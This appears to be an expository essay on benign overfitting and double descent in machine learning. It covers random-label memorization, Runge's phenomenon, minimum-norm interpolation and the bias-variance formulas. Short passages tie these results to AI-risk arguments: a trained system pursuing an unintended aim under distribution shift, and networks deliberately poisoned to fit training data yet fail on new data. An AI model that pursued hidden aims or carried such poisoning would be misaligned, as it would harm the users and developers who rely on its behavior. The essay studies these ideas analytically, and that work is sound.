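# Benign overfitting and double descent: does fitting training data exactly lead to extreme behavior?

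## Exact fitting and the reasons to expect harm from it

Benign overfitting and double descent are machine learning findings about models that fit their training data exactly. A model shows benign overfitting when it reproduces every answer in its training data, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new data. In double descent, error on new data falls as models get larger, rises to a peak around the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible, and then falls again. Both findings conflict with a long-standing rule in statistics textbooks that a model which follows noisy data too closely will predict badly. They also bear on a dispute about AI safety, because some arguments that advanced systems will behave badly assume that training drives a system to a perfect score on its objective.

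### Training error, test error and noise

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of judging from a mango's color and softness whether it is good to eat. The training data are mangoes that someone has already tasted. Each supplies an input x (the two measurements) and a label y (good or bad). A model is a function f with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs agree with the labels. A loss function ℓ scores each disagreement; for numerical answers the usual choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². Training error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training.

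Nearly all of the theory assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from a single fixed distribution. For mangoes, this means next week's fruit comes from the same stall, in the same mix. Under this assumption, a model f has a well-defined risk, L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. This is its expected loss on a new draw, and test error estimates it. If the stall changes its supplier, the assumption fails. Such a difference between training data and data in use is called distribution shift.

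Color and softness do not fully determine whether a mango is good. Suppose that one in ten turns out the opposite of what its measurements suggest, and that no function of those two measurements could predict which ones. Randomness or error of this kind in the labels is called label noise. The lowest error that any predictor could reach on a given distribution is the Bayes error, here 10%. A model's excess risk is its expected error minus the Bayes error, so a model that misjudges 13% of new mangoes has an excess risk of three percentage points. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) defines the Bayes error as the minimum over every possible function, whether or not the model could express it.

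### Many exact fits, one training procedure

A model interpolates its training data when it fits every example exactly, which in classification means 100% training accuracy. It is overparameterized when it has more parameters than an exact fit requires. Large neural networks often have several orders of magnitude more parameters than training examples, and they can fit even randomly labeled images.

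Noise makes an exact fit look suspicious. A model that interpolates the mango data has zero training error, but its error on new mangoes cannot be below 10%. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this gap is at least as large as the noise level, however much data one collects. The training error of an interpolating model is therefore no guide to its test error, and its excess risk could be close to zero or enormous.

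Some networks that fit their training data exactly predict well on new inputs, and others predict badly. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026) give a short argument for this in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*. If we add many more inputs to a set of n training examples, with labels of our choosing, a large enough network can fit the whole enlarged set. The network will probably predict well if the added labels are correct, and it will output nonsense if they are nonsense. Either way it fits the original n examples perfectly, so the loss on those examples is the same in both cases.

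All exact fits have the same training loss, so something else must determine which one a training method reaches. A method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some exact fits rather than others, even though nobody specified that preference. The best understood case is linear regression with more features than examples. There, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, ends at the minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero. This is the exact fit whose parameters have the smallest sum of squares. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) accordingly argues that overparameterization both makes interpolation possible and leaves room to select the right interpolating model.

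In regression, an exact fit is a global optimum, with zero loss at finite parameter values. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. For two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1 and a score s(x), this loss equals log(1 + exp(−y·s(x))). A score of 1 in the correct direction gives a loss of about 0.31, a score of 5 about 0.007 and a score of 10 about 0.00005. Once a linear classifier has every training example on the correct side, doubling all its weights doubles every score and lowers the loss again, so no finite weights are optimal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that what matters then is the direction in which the weights grow, and that gradient descent turns this direction toward the boundary with the widest margin.

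Even this depends on the optimizer. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that, on one family of datasets, the popular optimizer Adam approaches different boundaries depending on whether it processes one example or the full dataset at each step. Real training stops after finitely many steps, so for a classifier, "reaching the global optimum" usually means 100% training accuracy with a loss near zero.

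### The classical trade-off

The classical argument against exact fitting concerns the whole family of functions that a model can express, more than any single function in it. The argument relies on the family's capacity, which is roughly how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. Straight-line boundaries in the mango square have low capacity, and polynomial boundaries of unlimited degree have infinite capacity. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that if the capacity is finite and the sample is large enough, then with high probability every function in the family has a training error close to its true risk at the same time. In that case, the training error is a good estimate of the true risk for whichever function training picks.

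This is a reason to use small families, but a family can also be too small. If the true boundary between good and bad mangoes is curved, the best straight line will misjudge many of them even with more data, which is called underfitting. A larger family contains better functions, but it also makes it easier to pick a bad one that happens to match the sample. In statistical terms, a rigid model has high bias, meaning that it is wrong in the same way on every sample, while a flexible model has high variance, meaning that it follows the noise in its particular sample and would come out quite different on another. Test error was therefore expected to form a U when plotted against capacity, with underfitting on the left and overfitting on the right. The standard advice was to aim for the bottom of the U, often by adding a penalty on complexity and accepting some training error.

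People came to associate unusually close fits with poor predictions so strongly that many, as Bartlett and colleagues observe, use "overfitting" to mean both. The term "benign overfitting" makes sense only if "overfitting" refers to the fit alone.

The theorem supports a narrower claim than the advice. It gives a guarantee for families of limited capacity that holds for every distribution, including the worst one. A family without this guarantee may still predict well on the distributions that actually occur. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point in defense of the classical theory, arguing that its mathematics remains correct and that interpolating networks fall outside its conditions. The rise in test error on the right side of the U-shaped curve was an expectation that experience had mostly confirmed.

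### Runge's example

The best-known example of an exact fit causing harm dates from 1901, when the German mathematician Carl Runge studied polynomials that pass through equally spaced points on a smooth, bell-shaped curve. In the usual modern version, the curve is f(x) = 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1, and the eleven points are at x = −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1. A polynomial of degree 10 has eleven coefficients, so exactly one such polynomial passes through all the points.

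The polynomial has zero error at every sample point. At x = 0.1, midway between two points near the center, it is off by only about 0.04. Near the ends it swings far from the curve. At x = 0.94 the true value is about 0.04, but the polynomial's value is about 1.96. In *Exploring Runge's phenomenon*, Cosgun and Nies (2022) computed the largest error for a range of sample sizes and found that it grows as points are added. They also tried Chebyshev points, which are closer together toward the ends of the interval.

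| Number of points | Largest error, equal spacing | Largest error, Chebyshev points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 1.91 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 7.19 | 0.05 |
| 21 | 59.8 | 0.02 |
| 29 | 1,130.7 | 0.003 |

The reason lies in an exact formula for the error. With n + 1 sample points x₀, …, xₙ and the interpolating polynomial p,

f(x) − p(x) = [f⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(ξ) / (n+1)!] · (x − x₀)(x − x₁)…(x − xₙ)

for some ξ in the interval, where f⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is the (n+1)th derivative. With equal spacing the product of distances is far larger near the ends than in the middle; for the eleven points above it is about 87 times as large at 0.94 as at 0.1. The derivatives of Runge's curve, for all its smooth looks, grow faster in places than the factorial that divides them. Virginia Tech's *Interpolation Error Bounds*, a set of lecture notes, stresses that rounding in the computer has nothing to do with the result. Nor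 does label noise, since all eleven values are correct.

The same notes contain an example that points the other way. Polynomials are fitted to sin(x) at equally spaced points between −1 and 1, then used to predict it from −5 to 5, so four-fifths of the range holds no data. No derivative of the sine exceeds 1 in size, so the error of a degree-n polynomial is at most 10ⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!. This bound is huge for small n but shrinks to about three billionths by degree 40, where the exact fit predicts almost perfectly far outside its data. The fit is exact at the sample points in both examples, and the error elsewhere depends on the target function and on where the points lie.

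Runge's polynomial also has no freedom left, because it has exactly as many coefficients as data points. This puts it at the interpolation threshold of double descent, the smallest size at which the procedure can fit every point. Past that threshold, infinitely many polynomials fit the data with zero training error. Wein and Wojtowytsch studied what happens as the degree grows while the data stay fixed, and the result depends on the rule for choosing among these polynomials. One rule writes the polynomial as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials (a standard set of oscillating functions) and picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The curve then approaches zero almost everywhere between the points, and its average error stays bounded but is usually worse than that of a flat line at the average height. A second rule writes the polynomial in ordinary powers of x and minimizes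 the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This keeps the fit close to the target, though the proof covers only a restricted class of functions that excludes Runge's own. A third rule, which penalizes rapidly oscillating terms more heavily, produces double descent on a curve of Runge's type.

### From an exact fit to extreme behavior

The inference that matters for AI risk has three steps.

1. Training takes a system to the global optimum of its objective.
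2. That optimum fixes the system's behavior only on the training inputs.
3. So the system's behavior on other inputs will be extreme.

If this argument is sound, success in training is a warning sign, because developers can score a system only on the inputs they have, and a powerful system could do the most damage in situations they never tried. Otherwise, a case for danger needs further evidence about what training produces.

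Fitting the training data exactly determines a model's behavior only on the training inputs. This is close to a logical truth, because for any dataset there are functions that agree on all of it and disagree elsewhere. But it shows only that extreme behavior is compatible with a perfect score. To predict whether such behavior will occur, one needs to know which exact fit training will reach. In Runge's example, only one polynomial of the allowed degree passes through all the points, whereas an overparameterized network can fit its training data exactly in many different ways.

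The case for expecting exact fitting to be harmless also has a gap. The common explanation for why interpolating networks predict well is that training favors simple functions, meaning ones that have a small norm, are smooth or have a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the simplicity of an individual function depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that ties such simplicity to good prediction in the way that classical theory ties capacity to it. An implicit bias toward small norms helps on problems whose solutions have small norms. Whether exact fitting does harm therefore has to be settled case by case, by proving or measuring what a given procedure does on given data.

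"Extreme" is also ambiguous. It may mean a large average error on fresh data from the training distribution, which excess risk measures and most of the theory of interpolation addresses. Or it may mean a large error on rare inputs, or on inputs someone found by searching for the model's failures. Averages can hide such failures. For example, a predictor that is off by 100 on one input in a million and exact on the rest has a mean squared error of only 0.01. A good test score therefore rules out widespread error, but not a disastrous response to an input that an adversary picks.

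Arguments about AI risk mostly concern organized harmful behavior on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a system might pursue an aim its developers never intended when it meets conditions that training did not include. Such cases involve distribution shift, so theorems about new samples from the training distribution do not cover them. Runge's polynomial is also a poor model for this behavior. Its large errors near the ends of the interval serve no purpose, whereas a system pursuing a harmful aim in new conditions would have to perform well at whatever the aim required.

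## Networks that can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether standard networks can memorize their training data in practice. An overparameterized network can express an enormous range of functions, but training might only reach a small and sensible part of that range, in which case the classical theory would explain its good predictions. They replaced the label of every training image with a class chosen at random, so there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. They kept the images, the networks and the training settings the same.

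### Training on random labels

Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The four networks had between 24 and 35 parameters per training image. Two of them, scaled-down versions of the image classifiers Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small filters all over an image. The other two are multilayer perceptrons, a more generic design in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. These are the results without weight decay or data augmentation, two standard tools against overfitting:

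| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

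Two of the networks memorized all 50,000 random labels, and the other two missed fewer than 1%. Test accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, because the random labels had no relation to the images. Memorizing took longer than learning the true labels, but only by a small constant factor, and it required no change to the learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the pixels of each image differently or replaced the images with random noise. The networks still fit the training set, and they began to converge sooner than they had with random labels on real photographs. This is probably because noise images lie further apart than photographs of similar objects, which makes it easier to give each one an arbitrary label.

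In a larger test, the researchers trained a full-sized network, Inception V3, on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. With random labels, the network reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, where guessing gives 0.1%. It did not quite interpolate the training data, though the researchers had not tuned the training for random labels.

In other runs, each CIFAR-10 label was replaced with a random class with probability p, so p = 0.5 makes about 45% of the labels wrong. The network fit the training set perfectly at every noise level, and its test error rose steadily toward 90% as p approached 1. So at intermediate values of p, it memorized the wrong labels and still learned something from the right ones. These runs do not show how much of the added error came from memorizing wrong labels and how much from having fewer right ones.

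The remaining runs tested regularizers. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, data augmentation trains on cropped or otherwise altered images, and dropout switches off random units during training. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception scored 89.05% on the test set with weight decay and random cropping, and 85.75% without them. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where test accuracy was 77.84% with all three regularizers and 59.80% with none, though even the lower figure is about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing. Regularizers did not reliably prevent memorization. With weight decay, the small Inception still fit its random labels perfectly, while AlexNet failed to converge. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization can improve predictions but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good ones.

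### A small network that fits any labels

The same paper contains a proof that memorizing takes surprisingly few parameters. For any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each, and any n labels, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that fits all of them. It has the form

c(x) = w₁·max(⟨a, x⟩ − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ·max(⟨a, x⟩ − bₙ, 0),

where ⟨a, x⟩ multiplies each coordinate of x by the matching coordinate of a and adds up the results. The construction has three steps.

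1. Choose a so that ⟨a, x⟩ takes a different value for each of the n inputs. This places them along a line, at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ.
2. Put one threshold just before each position, so that b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ and so on. The jth unit then outputs zero for every input to the left of its threshold.
3. Set the weights from left to right. Only the first unit is active at t₁, so w₁ can produce the first label. At t₂ the second unit is active too, and w₂ corrects the total there without disturbing the first label. Each later weight works in the same way.

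Suppose the positions are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The weights are then 2, −6 and 10. The function fits all three labels exactly but, much like Runge's polynomial, varies wildly away from the data. It equals 2 at position 1.5, −2 at position 2.5 and 43 at position 10.

Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 2,352 numbers each. For these images, the construction needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in their smallest network. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Experiments were needed to show that ordinary training finds weights that fit random labels.

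### Why hidden limits cannot explain the results

The random-label runs rule out the idea that training reaches only a small, sensible family of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if the reachable family had low capacity, training error would be close to true risk on any data, including data with random labels. True risk on those labels is 90%, so training error would have to be near 90% as well, but it was zero or close to it. The training procedure was the same one that produces good classifiers from true labels, so that procedure must also be able to reach functions that memorize noise.

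One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is almost a description of this experiment. It assigns each input a random sign σᵢ = ±1 and asks how closely the best function in the family can match the signs, on average over many random draws:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n)·(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ].

If a family of functions with values ±1 can match every pattern of signs, it has R = 1, the highest possible value. The corresponding guarantee bounds true risk by the training error plus 2R plus a small term, so with R = 1 it allows any error rate from 0% to 100%. Another approach, uniform stability, measures how much the trained model can change when one training example changes. It is a worst-case property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for the run that learned and the run that memorized.

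More generally, suppose a bound on the gap between training and test error depends only on the network, the training method and the number of examples. It must cover the small Inception's random-label run, where the gap was 90 percentage points. It would then also allow a 90-point gap on true labels, where the actual gap was 14, so it is too loose to explain why the network did well. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that a bound can fail even when it covers only the classifiers that gradient descent actually returns. In their examples, these classifiers all have test error below some small ε, but a bound that has to hold for all of them at once still allows an error rate above 1 − ε.

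Some older bounds escape this problem because they depend on the particular function that training returns. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, emphasizes one that starts by giving every function h a weight P(h), with the weights fixed before anyone sees the data and adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

true risk ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

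With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a function that fits its training data exactly and has weight 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, roughly the weight for a 2,000-bit description, has a true risk of at most 11.8%. Random labels in ten classes allow 10ⁿ possible labelings, and the total weight is divided among them, so a function that fits a typical labeling has a weight of at most about 10⁻ⁿ. The square root then exceeds 1, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

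In their 2021 update, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues required any good measure of generalization to differ between natural and randomized data. Wilson argues that compression-based bounds meet this requirement, and cites one that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6%, with 95% confidence. Such a bound can limit the error of a network that has already been trained, but it doesn't explain why training found a function that compresses so well.

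### Bad optima close to good ones

Random labels change the data. As Wein and Wojtowytsch's argument implies, a large enough network can also fit the *true* labels exactly and predict badly. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, from Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland, built such networks. They trained them on a "poisoned" loss with two parts:

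(1 − β) × average of −log p(x, y) over the training set + β × average of −log[1 − p(x, y)] over a poison set.

Here p(x, y) is the probability the network gives to the correct label y, and β sets the balance between the two parts of the loss. The first part is the ordinary training loss. The second falls when the network is *wrong* about the poison set, a separate group of examples from the same distribution. With enough parameters, training brings both parts close to zero.

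The main demonstration used a toy problem with two classes of points in a spiral pattern. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of examples. It reached perfect training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy. Huang and colleagues then restarted training with the poisoned loss from parameter settings all along SGD's path. Near every one, they found other settings with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary and poisoned training started from the same parameters and both reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 97.1% after ordinary training and 28.2% after poisoned training.

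Huang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training misses these bad optima because they occupy far less volume in parameter space. Around each solution they measured the basin, the surrounding region where the loss stays below 0.1. For the house numbers, the basins of good solutions were larger than those of bad ones by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. Small differences in width can produce such large ratios because volume multiplies across dimensions. In a network with 269,722 parameters, such as one they trained on CIFAR-10, making a basin 10% wider in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10¹¹¹⁶⁴.

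However, a large basin does not by itself mean that a network will predict well. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 and MNIST that poisoned solutions usually have smaller basins. They then measured the basins of networks trained on a full dataset, using only a small part of that dataset for the measurement. These basins were smaller than those of networks trained on the small part alone, but the networks trained on the full dataset predicted far better. Volume may therefore explain both why training misses terrible solutions and why training on little data misses excellent ones.

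The difference in volume offers a way to spot a poisoned network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a test on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one poisoned, that behaved indistinguishably on the clean training images. The test identified the poisoned one by using only those images to estimate how much of parameter space produces behavior similar to each classifier's.

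Huang's bad optima came from a loss that rewarded errors, which no developer would use by accident. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, reached bad optima on the ordinary loss by changing only the starting point. They first trained a network to fit random labels on several altered copies of each CIFAR-10 image, then switched to the true labels and plain SGD. Training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 84.8% from a random start. SGD moved the parameters only about a fifth as far as it does from a random start. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, found that the internal features a network learns from random labels are less informative than random, untrained ones, which may partly explain the low test accuracy.

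Regularizers made a large difference here. With data augmentation, weight decay and momentum (which carries part of each update into the next), Liu and colleagues got 95.3% test accuracy from either starting point. Zhang's finding that networks can do without regularizers therefore holds for the usual random start but may not hold for an unlucky one.

Across these experiments, models with 100% training accuracy on the same correctly labeled CIFAR-10 photographs had test accuracies from 49% to 95%. The lowest was for a linear model on pixels and products of pixels, which Huang and colleagues trained for comparison. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) summarize Zhang's result in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* as showing that we may learn "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance. This partly supports and partly weakens the argument that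 a system at its global training optimum will behave pathologically. A perfect training score is no reassurance, because terrible optima often lie close to good ones. But ordinary training usually finds the good ones, a point Belrose and Pope emphasize in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, their contribution to the dispute over scheming.

### The same pattern in simpler models

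According to Wilson, none of this is unique to neural networks. The paper's simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w₁₅₀x¹⁵⁰, fitted by minimizing the error on the data plus a penalty of 2ʲwⱼ² on each coefficient wⱼ. The penalty doubles with every power of x, so a coefficient on x²⁰ is penalized about a million times as much as an equally large constant term. If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is that line, with all higher coefficients at zero. If the data are pure noise and the error term has enough weight, the fit uses the heavily penalized terms and passes through every point. Wilson shows that this same polynomial fits two smooth curves reasonably well and random noise perfectly.

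Wilson calls such a graded preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard limit on which functions a model can express. Another experiment compared the two by fitting polynomials of degree 2, degree 15, and degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. Over 100 repetitions on three target curves, with 10 to 100 training points, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as the other two throughout.

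Other simple models behave similarly. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), Smith and Le found that weakly regularized logistic regression on MNIST memorizes random labels and predicts well when trained on true ones. Wilson also relies on a result from *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), written with Izmailov. They used a Gaussian process, a method that starts by treating smooth functions as more probable and then updates on the data. It reached 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

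With true labels, though, its training accuracy was 72.8% and its test accuracy 54.3%, so it did not interpolate in the case where it predicted well. Zhang and colleagues solved exactly for a closely related model, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, which fit the true CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and reached 54% test accuracy. The exact solution is the one with minimum norm. In linear regression, it is possible to prove fully when such a solution can fit noise without harm.

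These examples are strong evidence that models people understand completely can fit noise and still predict well. They explain less about networks, because Wilson chose the polynomial's penalty, whereas a network has an implicit bias whose sources, Wilson accepts, are still poorly understood. Wilson also uses "benign overfitting" loosely, for any model that can fit pure noise but predicts well on structured data. The stricter meaning requires excess risk to approach zero when the training labels themselves are noisy. On partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels, the Gaussian process got steadily worse as the noise increased, as Zhang's networks had.

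## Test error beyond the interpolation threshold

Zhang and colleagues studied only networks large enough to memorize their training data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, varied model size from far too small for an exact fit to far larger than necessary. Test error followed the classical U for small models, then fell again for the very large models that practitioners prefer, typically ending below the U's lowest point. They named this curve double descent.

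### The double descent curve

Belkin and colleagues' clearest example used random Fourier features, which amount to a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Each feature is a wave across the space of possible images, with a random direction and wavelength. Training only adjusts how much of each wave to add. When there are more features than training examples, many combinations fit the data exactly, and they used the minimum-norm solution.

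They trained these models on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With 10,000 features, the smallest number that allowed an exact fit, the classifier had no predictive ability. Its accuracy recovered as they added features and eventually passed that of the best small model. A kernel machine, which is the limit of infinitely many features, did better than any model with a finite number.

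All the models past the threshold have zero training error, so Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to a decrease in the norm of the solution. Adding features enlarges the set of exact fits, which can then include fits with smaller norms. In the MNIST runs, the norm peaked at the threshold and then fell along with the test error. They also plotted two functions of one variable that fit the same ten points exactly. The function with 4,000 features was visibly smoother than the one with 40, and its rescaled norm was 159 instead of 695.

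A theorem in the same paper supports this explanation for data without label noise. If h* is the true function and h fits n examples exactly, then with high probability the largest error of h is below

A · exp(−B · (n/log n)^(1/d)) · (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖),

where d is the number of input coordinates and A and B are constants. A smaller norm gives a better guarantee. For images, though, the guarantee hardly improves with more data. With 784 pixels and 10,000 examples, (n/log n)^(1/d) is about 1.009, and a million examples would raise it only to 1.014. The case for small norms on MNIST therefore rests on the experiments.

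Ordinary networks with one hidden layer gave a similar curve. A network trained on 4,000 digits, with ten output scores each, has 40,000 numbers to match, and test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or some 50 hidden units. Belkin and colleagues reasoned that, by the same count, the threshold for ImageNet might be a billion parameters, more than many image classifiers had. This rule probably does not hold for deep classifiers, since Inception V3 fit nearly all of the random labels assigned to ImageNet images with roughly 24 million parameters.

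The peak itself had been observed before. *A brief prehistory of double descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989 work by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier on learning Boolean functions. The physicist Manfred Opper described it again in the 1990s. Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people noticed it. Classical statistics usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Researchers who used richer models almost always regularized them. And in neural networks the peak covers a narrow range of sizes, so anyone who tries only a few sizes can easily miss it.

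### Model size, training time and dataset size

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same curve in the kinds of networks used in practice. They mostly trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They varied its width, the number of filters in each layer, from very narrow up to the standard size, which has 64 filters in the first layer, and trained each version for up to 4,000 passes through the data. They also replaced between 0 and 20% of the training labels with random wrong classes, which stayed fixed for the whole run.

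On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error flattened out around the interpolation threshold and then kept falling, but corrupting the labels produced a peak there. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, a peak appeared even without added label noise. A peak also appeared in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, when they were trained to translate German into English and English into French. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a December 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, presented these results to readers concerned with AI risk.

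The number of parameters could not be the whole explanation, because the peak moved when the size of the network stayed the same. More label noise, more training examples and data augmentation all moved it toward larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that depends on the whole training procedure T, including the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training. The effective model complexity of T is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

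EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n examples ≤ ε },

where the examples come from the distribution in question and ε is small (they used 0.1). Their hypothesis compares this number with the actual number of training examples, n. If EMC is well below n or well above it, any change that raises EMC should lower test error. If the two are about equal, such a change may raise test error or lower it.

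There are three ways to bring EMC and n together, and each can produce a peak.

- **Model size.** A wider network can fit more examples, so EMC rises past n. This is the original form of double descent.
- **Training time.** A network that trains longer can also fit more examples. In large networks with noisy labels, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and fell again. In some runs it ended below its first low point. Medium-sized networks, which only just reached zero training error, followed a plain U, so it was best to stop them early.
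- **Dataset size.** More examples raise n past EMC. For some transformer sizes, going from 4,000 to 18,000 training sentences made translation *worse*.

More training data usually lowers test error, as it did here for networks well away from the interpolation threshold. But it also shifts the error peak toward larger models, so a model near the new peak can perform worse despite the extra examples.

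The peaks without added noise suggest that random label errors are not essential. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute these peaks to misspecification, a mismatch between the true pattern and what the model can readily express. Suppose a hidden rule, too complicated for the network to learn, decides which labels are wrong. The Bayes error would be zero, because a predictor that knew the rule would make no mistakes. But the network could not distinguish these errors from random ones, so its test error would show the same peak.

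The hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how far EMC must be from n before the peak ends, or why they chose 0.1. EMC can also be impractical to compute for a very large model, because it requires training on larger and larger datasets until the model can no longer fit them. The hypothesis organizes the observations well but does not explain why test error should peak where EMC equals n.

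### Why error peaks at the threshold

Linear regression provides an explanation that one can check by hand. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analyzed a model with p features and n training examples. In the simplest version, the features are independent and equally informative, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is

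y = β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + noise,

where the squares of the true coefficients add up to r² and the noise has variance σ². The method is least squares, with the minimum-norm solution when there are several exact fits. Let γ = p/n, so the interpolation threshold is at γ = 1. As n and p grow together, the excess risk approaches

- σ² · γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1,
- r² · (1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1.

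The terms with σ² are the variance, and the term with r² is the squared bias. Here are the values for r² = 5 and σ² = 1, with the squared norm of the fitted coefficients from a companion formula in the same paper:

| γ = p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
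| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.6 |

Always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 5. Least squares does far worse near the threshold, and the formula goes to infinity at γ = 1. Huang and Deng (2026) therefore compare the interpolation threshold to a phase transition in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

The variance becomes very large because n examples barely determine n coefficients. Some combination of features will hardly vary across the training data. If it varies by only 0.01, fitting a label error of 1 along that combination requires a coefficient of 100. A new input may well vary by 1 in the same direction, and its prediction will then be off by 100.

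Past the threshold, the variance falls because the minimum-norm solution can spread each correction over more features, so every coefficient can be smaller. The bias rises because n examples provide information about the true coefficient vector along only n of the p directions, and the solution sets its components along the remaining directions to zero.

The fits at γ = 1.1 and γ = 2 both have zero training loss, but the first has three times the excess risk of the second. In this model, extreme error comes from fitting the data exactly with barely enough parameters to do so.

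In this example, the second descent reaches a minimum excess risk of about 3.47 at γ ≈ 1.8, which is still higher than the risk of every fit with γ below about 0.77. Beyond that minimum, the bias grows faster than the variance falls, and the risk climbs toward 5. Double descent is therefore a different claim from benign overfitting. It describes the shape of the risk curve, which can fall from its peak and still end at a high level. Overfitting is benign only if excess risk goes to zero, which requires further conditions on how the features vary and where the signal lies.

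The same table also shows the effect of dataset size. Suppose p is fixed at 1,000 features, so that the true pattern never changes. With 500 examples, γ is 2 and the excess risk is 3.5. With about 909 examples, γ is 1.1 and the excess risk is 10.45, about three times as high. It falls to 1 only with 2,000 examples. Nakkiran's transformers similarly got worse with more sentences.

Hastie and colleagues also found versions of the model that predict best when they are large. If the true pattern depends on features that the model leaves out, adding features reduces what it misses, and risk can be lowest past the threshold. In another version, all the features are noisy measurements of a few underlying variables. Each new feature adds information about those variables, so risk can keep falling as p grows without limit. This looks much more like what people see in neural networks. The theory applies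 best to real networks when training changes the parameters very little, because such a network is close to linear in its parameters. It does not directly describe networks that learn new features during training.

### Data points and features inside a small network

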